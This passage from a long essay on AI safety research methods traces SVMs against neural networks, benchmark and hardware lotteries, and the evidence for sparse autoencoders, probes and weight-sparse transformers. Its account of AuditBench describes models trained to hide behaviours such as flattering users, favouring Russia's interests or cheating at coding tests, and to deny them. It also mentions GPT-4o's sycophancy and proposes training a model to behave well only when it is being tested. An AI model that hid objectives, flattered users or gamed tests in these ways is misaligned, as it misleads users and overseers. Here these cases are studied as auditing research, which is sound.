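| With copies distorted like wobbly handwriting | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.39–0.49 |

In 1998, the best SVM misclassified 0.8% of the MNIST test images, and the best combination of convolutional networks misclassified 0.7%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the gap was ten digits, about as small a difference as the test could measure.

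The table lists "0.6 or 0.8" for the SVM that DeCoste and Schölkopf published in 2002 because two sources give different figures. Simard and colleagues give 0.6%, which would tie with their own convolutional network trained on similar copies. Bengio and LeCun give 0.80%. Schölkopf had already reached 0.8% by 1998, so the lower figure is probably correct for 2002. The difference matters because Bengio and LeCun were arguing that kernel methods had fallen behind.

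Plain networks clearly lost to SVMs at first. In 1998, one with 1,000 units in its hidden layer (the layer between input and output) got 4.5% wrong, more than three times the SVM's 1.4%. Five years later, Simard and colleagues got 1.6% wrong with 800 units on the same original digits. They suggested that computers about thirty times faster had allowed many more passes through the data, and that a different measure of error had sped up training. Plain networks had scored badly for lack of computing power and tuning, but the improvement only brought them roughly level with SVMs.

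Convolutional networks became less popular even though they had not been beaten on the benchmark. Simard and colleagues report that in 2000 the organisers of the main conference found that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely to be. *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from a 2012 course on neural networks, attributes the preference to SVMs needing less expertise, producing repeatable results and having much better theory.

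There was also a substantive reason, which was that networks with many layers, apart from convolutional ones, were hard to train. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that such networks had generally done no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often worse. According to the lecture, computers were thousands of times too slow, and recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, disappointed researchers most. So anyone who said in 2000 that deep networks didn't work was right about most of them.

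### The 2007 argument and the 2012 result

Bengio and LeCun thought that kernel methods had a deeper problem than the computation needed to compare pairs. A Gaussian kernel compares images pixel by pixel. By that measure, a U can be closer to an O in the same place than to the same U moved a few pixels sideways. An SVM can handle such shifts if it has templates of the letter in many positions, but it needs them for every combination of position, size, slant and stroke width. If there were six independent kinds of variation, each with ten versions, one letter shape would need a million templates. A network with several layers can detect strokes first and then combine them into letters, so it doesn't need a separate template for every combination.

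They also gave a mathematical example, the parity function, which reports whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A circuit with several layers can compute it for 32 bits using 31 gates, each combining two inputs. A two-layer circuit made of AND and OR gates needs about two billion. The number of terms a Gaussian kernel machine needs also grows exponentially with the number of bits. Kernel machines can represent almost any function, but this is of little use if the representation is impossibly large.

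For a practical test they used NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals. The harder version had 291,600 pairs of training images, in which the toys varied in position, size and lighting and stood against cluttered backgrounds. The SVM misclassified 43.3% of the test images, compared with 7.2% for a convolutional network. The network also took about half as much computation to train and classified new images about fifty times faster.

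Bengio and LeCun then removed the network's last layer and trained an SVM on the features the network had learned. The error fell to 5.9%, lower than with either method alone. The earlier SVM had therefore failed because it relied on a fixed measure of similarity between raw pixels, not because its classifier was convex.

The comparison put SVMs at a disadvantage. LeCun had helped to create both the benchmark and the network, and the SVM received raw pixels. Practitioners at the time usually gave SVMs features designed by hand, as Bengio and LeCun pointed out. Their objection that this took too much human labour for each new task is fair, but the SVM they tested was still a weaker baseline than the one people used.

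The ImageNet competition of 2012 provided a much stronger baseline. Entrants had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as right if the correct category was among a program's five guesses. A convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained on graphics processors, got 15.3% wrong, while the runner-up got 26.2% wrong. The runner-up fed hand-designed image measurements that had grown out of kernel methods into ordinary classifiers. These classifiers needed no table of pairs, so n² scaling can't explain why it lost. The result fits the other part of the 2007 argument much better, that fixed features would be the weakness.

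Bengio and LeCun were less successful at predicting how deep networks would improve. They saw great promise in training the layers one at a time on unlabelled data before the main training, but the 2012 network did not use this step.

### When learned features need fewer examples

Later theory explains why the two families could perform so similarly on some tasks and so differently on others. If a network is very wide and its weights barely move during training, it behaves almost exactly like a kernel method. But some tasks are easy for networks to learn and not for kernels. Ghorbani and colleagues cite the task of imitating a single artificial neuron with d inputs. A network can learn this from roughly d log d examples, while the corresponding kernel's error stays above a fixed level even if the number of examples grows as any power of d.

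Ghorbani and colleagues studied data in which only a few directions matter. Suppose each example consists of d = 1,024 numbers, but the right answer depends on only d₀ = 16 combinations of them. Let r² be how many times more the data vary along those 16 directions than along the others. The difficulty for a kernel depends on an effective dimension:

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

A kernel needs roughly d_eff to the power ℓ examples to learn the part of a pattern that involves products of up to ℓ of the combinations. For products of two, that is 1,024², or about a million, if the data vary equally in every direction. If the data vary 64 times as much along the relevant directions, it is 16², or 256. The theorem applies as d becomes very large, so these figures illustrate proportions, not exact requirements. A network can find the 16 directions during training, and in the team's simulations its error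 depended much less on r than the kernel's did.

The team then tried the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Networks and kernels were about equally accurate on the original pictures. The researchers added noise to the fine detail in both the training and test pictures, so the pictures varied more in ways unrelated to the type of clothing. As the noise increased, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the networks'.

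An easy benchmark can thus hide the advantage of learning features. In small, tidy pictures of digits or clothes, most of the variation is relevant to the answer, so a fixed kernel performs adequately. A supporter who says that a new method only needs a harder task can follow Ghorbani and colleagues. The supporter would name the property that makes a task hard for the baseline, change it step by step, and check whether the ranking changes.

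Kernel methods can also learn features, so a contrast between "kernels" and "feature learning" no longer describes the whole field. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues developed the recursive feature machine, published in its current form in 2024. It starts as an ordinary kernel machine, measures which directions in the input change the predictions most, gives those directions more weight in the similarity function, and trains again. It repeats this cycle several times. In 2025 some of the same researchers applied it to the activations of language models to detect and steer concepts. Kernel methods, which lost to neural networks in 2012, are now a source of new interpretability methods.

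### The argument from analogy

People who apply this history to AI safety conclude that a new safety method's losses to a baseline should be discounted. They assume that neural networks lost to kernel methods for reasons unrelated to their potential, and that the new method resembles neural networks in the respect that mattered.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives a careful version of the analogy. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, co-authored *AxBench*, so he knew how badly SAEs can do. He describes neural network research as "once mocked as a dead-end" and says that language generation and reinforcement learning also moved from the margins of the field to its centre. Having seen this happen, he is reluctant to dismiss anything out of hand, and he worries about steering people away from topics that turn out to be important.

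His conclusion is more modest than the general argument. He objects to dismissing interpretability as a whole and recommends judging each of its claims separately. Someone who follows that advice can still count an SAE's loss to a linear probe against the SAE.

The history only partly supports the premise about potential. Plain networks scored badly in 1998 because they lacked computing power and tuning. Deep networks without convolution did badly for longer and then became extremely good, and today's language models mostly belong to this group. But convolutional networks, the kind that won in 2012, had matched or beaten SVMs all along. Researchers who ignored them did so because of theory, convenience and fashion, even though the scores were a reason to keep working on them. This part of the history shows the risk of neglecting a method with good scores because its theory is poor, but it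 gives no reason to discount a method's bad scores.

The premise about resemblance has a different problem when the baseline is a linear probe. The SVM in the NORB test used raw pixels, whereas a linear probe uses features that a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text. The probe is much closer to the combination that got 5.9% wrong, a simple convex classifier on top of a neural network's features. Probes also don't need a table of pairs, and the time to train one grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. If larger models learn better features, probes may improve without further research on probes, so supporters of SAEs can't assume that their baseline will stay the same.

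### Methods that never recovered

Potts ends his essay with four fields that people once considered obscure and irrelevant: theoretical physics, number theory, information theory and neural networks. All four are on the list because they later became important. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from successes alone because the failures are harder to see.

Suppose 200 methods lose to their baselines and 10 later overtake them. A collection of famous comebacks would then contain ten true stories in which the critics were wrong, but a losing method's chance of recovering would be only 5%. The same ten stories would exist if 20 methods had lost, making the chance 50%, or if 2,000 had, making it 0.5%. Being mocked or ignored doesn't help identify future winners, because it happens to the failures too.

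One forgotten failure in the history of neural networks is the procedure for training a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data. In 2007 it looked very promising. It had cut the error on the original digits to 0.95% without using any knowledge of the pixel layout, compared with 1.4% for an SVM. Prominent researchers backed it and could explain why it should work. Hardly anyone trains networks that way now, although learning from unlabelled data in general has become central to AI. A person judging by the analogy in 2007 would have had as much reason to support this procedure as to support convolutional networks.

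Some of Potts's examples also don't involve a method that recovered after losing a comparison. People thought number theory had no practical use until somebody applied it to encryption, and number theorists had not been losing to another group at that task before then. The example is a good argument for tolerating research without an obvious application, but we can learn little from it about a method that people have already tried on a practical task and found worse than a simple alternative.

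### What made neural networks promising before 2012

In 2007, a funder could have made the case for convolutional networks without any analogy, because the networks were already useful for some tasks. Companies used them to read bank cheques, recognise handwriting on tablet computers and find faces in video. In his slides, LeCun (2006) listed handwriting recognition, face detection and everyday object recognition as tasks on which structured deep networks beat kernel machines.

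There was also direct evidence that neural networks benefited from more data. In 1998 researchers had trained one on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and its error was still falling at the largest size. Adding 540,000 distorted copies cut the error further, from 0.95% to 0.8%. Five years before the ImageNet result, Bengio and LeCun had published a specific explanation of why kernel methods would struggle as images became more varied. The NORB experiment tested that explanation and could have shown it to be wrong.

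SAEs have less of this kind of support, since their niches are few and narrow. A larger SAE has room for more concepts, which is a reason to expect SAEs to improve with size. But it isn't a reason to expect linear probes to get worse at recognising harmful requests, a task on which they already score almost perfectly.

For dangers that nobody has labelled, SAEs have an argument like the one from 2007, because the work of labelling examples for probes grows with the number of dangers. The analogy is therefore more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting familiar ones, although most published comparisons are about detection. Activation oracles also fit the pattern better than SAEs do at detection, since their developers name a resource (more varied training questions) that they expect to improve the oracles' answers.

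### Progress without a clear score

Anyone could check whether a program had read a digit or labeled a photo correctly. Researchers could therefore notice small improvements, compare methods from rival groups, and quickly agree that neural networks were better when one cut the error on ImageNet by more than ten percentage points in 2012. Many safety properties can't be scored this way. If investigators look for a hidden objective in a deployed model and find nothing, they usually can't tell whether the objective is absent or the method missed it.

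A new method might be getting better at finding hidden objectives without anyone being able to show it, in which case a poor score on a more convenient task would be misleading. But researchers can also believe they are making progress when they are not. SAE designs improved for years on tests where, as Korznikov and colleagues later found, SAEs with randomly fixed parts score almost as well as trained ones. Neural network researchers rarely had to worry about this, because the error rate on digit recognition measured what they were trying to improve.

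Potts acknowledges that he still cannot point to a success story for interpretability in safety. He discusses an episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People detected the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's activations or weights to diagnose the fault. Potts writes that a meaningful contribution from interpretability in this case would have convinced him that it could work for safety.

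Potts also asks what he would do if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks. He would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. This is a better argument for pursuing interpretability than the history of neural networks. Like Bengio and LeCun in 2007, Potts identifies a condition under which the baseline should fail, and researchers can create that condition deliberately, for instance by training a model to behave well whenever it can tell it is being tested.

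## How the choice of benchmark decides the winner

A test designed so that the baseline should fail favours the new method. Standard benchmarks also favour some methods, although their designers rarely intend it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its name. It defines the lottery as the overall fragility of benchmarking in machine learning, in which many factors "other than fundamental algorithmic superiority" may make a method seem superior. The paper most thoroughly measures task selection bias, the effect of the choice of tasks on which method comes out ahead.

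### Rankings that change with the tasks

SuperGLUE is a suite of eight language tasks that ranks models by their average score. Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked about 55 models on different combinations of these tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. When the researchers compared the top three models rather than just the winner, almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed. Many of the models were variants of one design, the transformer, so this shows how easily similar models change places. A method that is far ahead on every task would rank first on any set of four.

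The choice of tasks also decided the winner among image models. VTAB has 19 tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and questions about the layout of a scene. Of the 32 models compared, a different one came first in each group. The researchers also compared the ranking on each task with the overall ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average was about 0.60, which means that roughly one pair of models in five was ordered differently. On a few tasks the correlation was negative.

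RL Unplugged, a benchmark suite for programs that learn to act from recorded data, compared seven methods on 46 Atari games. The ranking on a single game had an average correlation of about 0.49 with the overall ranking, so on average about a quarter of the pairs of methods were in the opposite order. The overall ranking also depended on whether it used the mean or the median across games.

A model can win a benchmark overall without coming first on any of its tasks. On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks. Removing the path-tracing task put a different model in first place, and removing the nested-list task put a third model there.

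### Dropping one task out of four

An invented example shows the arithmetic behind such reversals. A laboratory tests two detectors of harmful requests on four kinds of request and records the percentage of each kind that each detector classifies correctly.

| Task | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hacking | 90 | 86 |
| Weapons | 85 | 82 |
| Fraud | 80 | 77 |
| Requests written in code words | 60 | 80 |
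| Average of all four | 78.75 | 81.25 |
| Average without code words | 85 | 81.7 |

The new method has the higher average score across all four tasks, but the baseline has the higher average if the laboratory drops the code-word task. The baseline also wins three of the four tasks, so a laboratory that counted wins instead of averaging scores would prefer it even with the full set. Whether the code-word task belongs in the benchmark depends on how often attackers use code words, which the scores don't measure.

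### Diversity and stability

A natural remedy is to include more tasks, and more varied ones, but *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) found that more diverse benchmarks are also more sensitive. The paper treats a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. A benchmark is diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and sensitive if changes that ought to be irrelevant can alter the final ranking.

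For benchmarks that average scores, their irrelevant change replaces some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order. In the example above, the new method leads by 20 points on code words and trails by 10 points in total on the other tasks. Randomising half the answers in the code-word task would cut its lead there to 10 points and produce an overall tie. Randomising any more would put the baseline ahead, even though the ranking of the two methods had not changed on any task.

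Some benchmarks use only the rankings and score each model by how often it beats the others. In these benchmarks, the irrelevant change is adding more models. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, two of which tie for first place. Adding a fourth model breaks the tie, even though the original three stay in the same order on every task, because the fourth model loses to one of the leaders more often than to the other.

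Across seven benchmarks that average scores, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96. In OpenLLM, the most diverse of the seven, noise could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs, compared with 12% in SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly agree. These are worst cases, found by a program that searched for the most damaging noise and could randomise nearly all of a task's answers, which comes close to deleting the task. When at least half of every task was left intact, the figure for OpenLLM fell to 13%.

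Repeating a single task many times makes a benchmark stable, but the benchmark then measures only one thing. A safety benchmark that covers very different dangers will probably have an unstable overall ranking, so its users should look at the score for each danger and decide for themselves which dangers matter.

### Detection and discovery

Most of the tests that SAEs have lost are labelled classification tasks, which suit supervised probes. But researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have thought to label, whereas an SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts from unlabelled data.

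Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs have a mixed record because tasks differ in whether the user already knows the relevant concept. SAEs have done badly in detection and steering, where the user knows the concept and wants to act on it. They have done well where the user wants a concept as the answer. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it beforehand as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a publisher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

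Their main evidence is a study of this kind led by Rajiv Movva, a co-author of the paper. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, such as news headlines with a record of how many readers each attracted. They selected the features that best predicted the outcome and had a language model describe each one in words. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or using older techniques based on topics and word sequences, and people who rated the hypotheses found them more helpful.

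The other main example is a study of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. Researchers found a feature for "rabbit" active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second line, which ends in that word. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead, and experiments that altered the features supported the idea.

Peng and colleagues also give a good reason why an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can label the headlines directly and check the claim without the SAE. A feature that misses a third of the protest headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still suggest the right hypothesis.

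The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. Only the headline study compared SAEs with other methods for the same task, and the distinction between known and unknown concepts came after the results were in. Replying publicly to Marks, a member of the Google DeepMind team accepted that SAEs could help generate hypotheses but doubted that they did so better than black-box methods.

### Two tests of discovery in 2026

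Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested that doubt in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Model diffing means finding out how two models behave differently without knowing in advance what to look for. The researchers gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In the baseline, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and a program grouped similar differences and summarised each group. In the SAE method, a separate model with an SAE processed all the answers, and the researchers looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers than the other's.

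The researchers made three comparisons and checked the resulting claims on 500 new prompts. The SAE method and the baseline were about equally accurate, and other language models rated their findings about equally interesting. The baseline's descriptions were more general. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the baseline reported that the model organised information in tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. Only the baseline found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

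Neither method found the hidden behaviour of a model trained to assume the user was female. Both methods used only the model's answers, and its answers to these prompts never expressed the assumption. The study therefore counts against SAEs as tools for analysing text, but it gives little evidence about what an SAE might find in the activations of the model under investigation. The study's scores also cover only the differences that a method reported, so they can't show which method missed more.

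*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did give its investigator access to activations, and the researchers knew the right answers. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and taught them not to confess. The investigator, a language model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers measured how much its success rate rose when they gave it an extra tool.

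The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box one. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. SAEs helped little on any type of target.

SAEs had their clearest success on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it. But it did so in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools. The model was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used while developing their tools, so the result may overstate how well all of the tools work.

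*AuditBench* was a hard test for SAEs in some respects. Another team had made the SAEs for the original Llama model, so they may have lacked features for whatever the extra training added. The investigator saw their output only for a fixed list of 50 prompts, and it missed some useful clues there. For a model that cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected answers, the SAE's output included features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces useful evidence when tested alone but doesn't help the investigator reach the right conclusion.

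The ranking of tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the targets. Some targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. On targets trained on documents with the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets trained on conversations with the stronger kind, the investigator did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with conversation alone, and no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark with only the easier targets would have made white-box tools look useful. Nobody knows which targets most resemble a model that becomes dangerous by accident.

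### Whether the scores in SAEBench agree

*AuditBench* compares different kinds of tool, while *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) mainly compares SAEs with one another. Its eight measures cover how well single features match known concepts, how well a language model can describe the features, how accurately the SAE rebuilds activations, and whether it keeps separate concepts apart. Simple baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks, but the researchers kept those tasks for broad coverage. A record score on SAEBench therefore doesn't show that an SAE is better than a probe.

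Different SAEs often do best on different measures. Among more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, the Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight measures but was worse than several others at rebuilding activations, which developers had mostly tried to improve. Making SAEs larger generally improved the descriptions and the rebuilt activations, but for most designs it made concepts harder to separate. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

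*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the reliability of the measures used to compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Rankings from different measures had a correlation of 0.44 for four very different SAEs, but 0.08, close to no agreement, for four similar ones, the kind of comparison developers usually make. On several measures, retraining from three random starting points produced three different winners.

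Two of the measures failed more basic checks. The first tests whether removing a few features can rid a classifier of a bias, such as treating all doctors as male. Chanin built a perfect SAE out of the true features in artificial data, but it scored below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs on this measure. The second measure tests whether removing the features for one category leaves other categories alone. At some settings, scores on both measures fell as SAEs received more training. Two of the Matryoshka design's five wins came on these measures.

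The most reliable measure of SAE quality was based on the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled. This is awkward for supporters of SAEs because those tasks test the detection of labelled concepts, while the strongest argument for SAEs concerns concepts that nobody has labelled.

### Naming the favourable task in advance

If the choice of task can decide the winner, supporters of any method can keep looking until they find a task on which it wins. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of beating the baseline on any one task by luck. After 20 independent tasks, the chance of at least one win is 64%. Selection can mislead even when nobody intends it. A paper about only the 14 of 113 tasks for which Kantamneni and colleagues' procedure picked an SAE probe would have looked like strong evidence for SAEs. Dehghani and colleagues call deliberate or careless task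 selection "rigging the lottery". Much of AI safety lacks agreed benchmarks, and they think rigging is most likely in such fields, where researchers can fit the test to the method.

Supporters can answer this objection by stating, before they run the test, which task their method should have an advantage on, why, and what the strongest baseline they can think of is. The reason matters most, because it helps critics look for a better baseline and helps everyone interpret a loss.

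Marks came close to doing this with the classifier that guessed professions from biographies. He thinks that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability lies in discovering problems nobody anticipated, and that more of it lies in problems people know about but can't isolate with labelled data. An example is telling whether a model gives the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the user believes, when the two are nearly always the same in the available data. He expected SAE features to help with the biographies because they could remove the influence of gender without labelled data that separated gender from profession.

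Because he had stated the reason, critics could see what a rival method would need to do, and deleting gendered words met that requirement. Another participant questioned the reason itself, doubting that such problems would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. A supporter who names a task should be ready to show that better data would not solve it with less effort.

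The hidden assumption about the user's gender suggests a suitable test for SAEs. Supporters could predict that an SAE applied to the target model's own activations will reveal assumptions that the model rarely expresses in its answers. Such assumptions give black-box methods little to work with. The baseline would be the best black-box tools from *AuditBench*, with the same budget. The target models would have to cover several kinds of training, and none could have been used to tune the tools. If the SAE lost, its supporters could not easily blame the task, since they would have chosen it.

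## How hardware, software and accumulated tuning favour established methods

Even on a well-chosen task, a new method may lose because the baseline runs on chips that suit it, uses software that programmers have improved for years, and starts from settings that earlier researchers found by trial and error. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) introduced that term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

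### How cheap operations attract research

Modern AI chips multiply matrices (large tables of numbers) very quickly. A researcher with a fixed budget can therefore run many more experiments on an idea that consists mostly of matrix multiplication than on one that needs something else, so she is more likely to get it working. Other researchers build on her result, and chip designers who want their business devote more of the next chip to matrix multiplication. This makes ideas that rely on other operations even more expensive to try. For this reason, a post on the blog of SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, warns against thinking of the hardware lottery as a single draw.

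Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential training algorithm by the 1980s, but large networks need enormous numbers of calculations, and ordinary processors do only a few at a time. Graphics processors, developed for video games, do thousands at once. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, with a project a year later that needed two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. Small convolutional networks had already matched SVMs on ordinary processors, so it was mainly large networks that needed better hardware.

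Software can also favour established methods. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested how well code moves between graphics processors (GPUs) and TPUs, Google's AI chips. They took about 65 functions from each of three popular libraries and ran the libraries' own tests on both kinds of chip. On TPUs, 44% of PyTorch functions failed at least some of their tests, compared with 8% on GPUs. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Functions from JAX, a library designed with TPUs in mind, rarely failed on either chip, and 91.8% of them were faster on the TPU.

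The slowest case was a PyTorch function that sorts numbers, which took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU. These tests measured single functions, so a whole program would rarely slow down by a factor of 6,000, but one badly supported function can make an idea impractical. Even PyTorch's 20 most used functions failed on TPUs about as often as the rest.

### Tuning as a hidden budget

Established methods also benefit from tuning, the search for good settings such as how fast a model learns. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to show how much a comparison depends on it. Researchers normally try many settings for each method and report only the best result. Dodge and colleagues use all the results to estimate how good the best would be, on average, after n random tries:

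expected best of n = sum over each score v of v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

V is the score from one random try, and the bracket is the chance that the best of n tries scores exactly v. Suppose four settings of a new method score 30, 32, 34 and 40, while four settings of the baseline score 35, 36, 36 and 37. With one try each, the baseline has the higher expected best score, 36 to 34. With two tries it is still ahead, 36.4 to 36.0, but with three the new method is ahead, 37.2 to 36.6. A team with only enough compute for two tries would probably reject the method that a team with more compute would choose.

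Dodge and colleagues found this pattern in real data. In sorting sentences by sentiment, a simple classifier based on word counts did better than a convolutional network when each had fewer than ten tuning tries, and the network did better with more. Another comparison tested three ways of giving a classifier information about words, and each was best at some computing budget. The simplest was best with under two hours of computing, and the most elaborate with ten days.

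Giving both methods the same number of tries doesn't remove the whole advantage. Researchers still have to choose which settings to try, and Dodge and colleagues took their ranges for both classifiers from earlier studies. The first team to work on a new method has no such studies to use. The curve also ends at the number of tries the team has made, and Dodge and colleagues explicitly don't extrapolate beyond it. If a new method is still improving at that point, the team has a reason to run more tries, but the curve can't show what several years of redesign would achieve.

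### A language model with most of its weights at zero

In November 2025 OpenAI published an interpretability method that is badly suited to current chips. In an ordinary, or dense, neural network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and usually responds to several unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which each neuron has only a few connections, hoping that people could then follow what each neuron does. OpenAI called this approach "a very ambitious bet" in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

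Training starts with a dense network similar to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and uses Python code. After each adjustment of the weights, the program keeps the largest ones in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily during the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can come back if a later adjustment makes it large enough.

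The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model depended on it.

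The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later layer finds the position the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the model must close the quotation.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and when they tested such lists, the model did leave out a bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that studying a sparse model can teach us something about ordinary ones.

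Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions, whereas making it larger without adding nonzero weights improves both. Suppose a matrix connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others using 10,000 nonzero weights, or ten per neuron. If both sides double to 2,000 neurons, each neuron has five, and training can place the 10,000 weights among four million positions instead of one million. Training on more text was less helpful, because it improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

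Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability.

### How much of the penalty comes from the chips

Gao and colleagues describe the hardware in enough detail for a rough estimate. The H100, a common Nvidia chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, but only about 60 trillion in all its other circuits. Tensor Cores work on solid blocks of numbers. If a matrix has only a few scattered nonzero weights, the chip can either multiply whole blocks that are nearly all zeros, or skip the zeros by using the other circuits, which are about 16 times slower.

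If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, skipping the zeros requires a thousandth of the multiplications and should in theory be about 60 times faster. The real gain would be smaller, because fetching scattered numbers from memory is slow. Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros helps only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Still, hardware and software designed for dense models could account for much of the time it takes to run a finished sparse model.

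Better chips would help much less with training. For each weight matrix, a training step needs three multiplications of about equal size. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to the previous layer, and the third computes how each weight should change. Sparse weights reduce the work in the first two. The third stays dense because it must cover even the weights at zero, in case one should become nonzero again. Even if a perfect chip did the first two multiplications instantly, training would be at most three times faster. Since the model is still partly dense during the first half of training, the saving over the whole run would be closer to twofold, which would leave most of a hundredfold penalty in place.

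The rest of the training penalty therefore comes from the method in its present form. Gao and colleagues think researchers could reduce it, for example by waiting many steps between searches for weights to bring back. They also got large speedups in their own software by replacing PyTorch's standard routine for finding the largest weights, which relies on sorting, with a faster search. But they doubt that even purpose-built chips could close the gap, because a chip that can send any weight to any arithmetic circuit needs a lot of wiring, which leaves less room for the circuits.

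Hooker was more optimistic in 2020, when she thought the next few generations of chips or specialised software would probably support scattered zeros. This has partly happened for activations. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents GPU software that uses their scattered zeros to make a model with two billion weights 20.5% faster to run and 21.9% more efficient to train. These gains are useful but far smaller than a factor of 100.

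### What researchers found in 2026

A hardware penalty is only worth removing if the method does what its supporters say, and the follow-up evidence is mixed. Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment on three language tasks in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026). Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but only some did on the third. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 neurons and other small parts that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason for the model to have learned this rule. The real version of the task needed about ten parts.

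Drori concluded that the search can construct a circuit the model doesn't use, and blamed the search rather than sparse training. Gao and colleagues froze the unused parts at their average activations, whereas Drori set them to zero, a choice he later thought might have made his circuits less faithful. His result is a reason to distrust circuit size as the main measure of success, though it doesn't refute theirs. His code also trained sparse models about three times faster than OpenAI's published code, so there were still easy improvements to make.

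Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. By their strictest standard, they could explain 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training seems to make weights easier to understand, though most remain unexplained.

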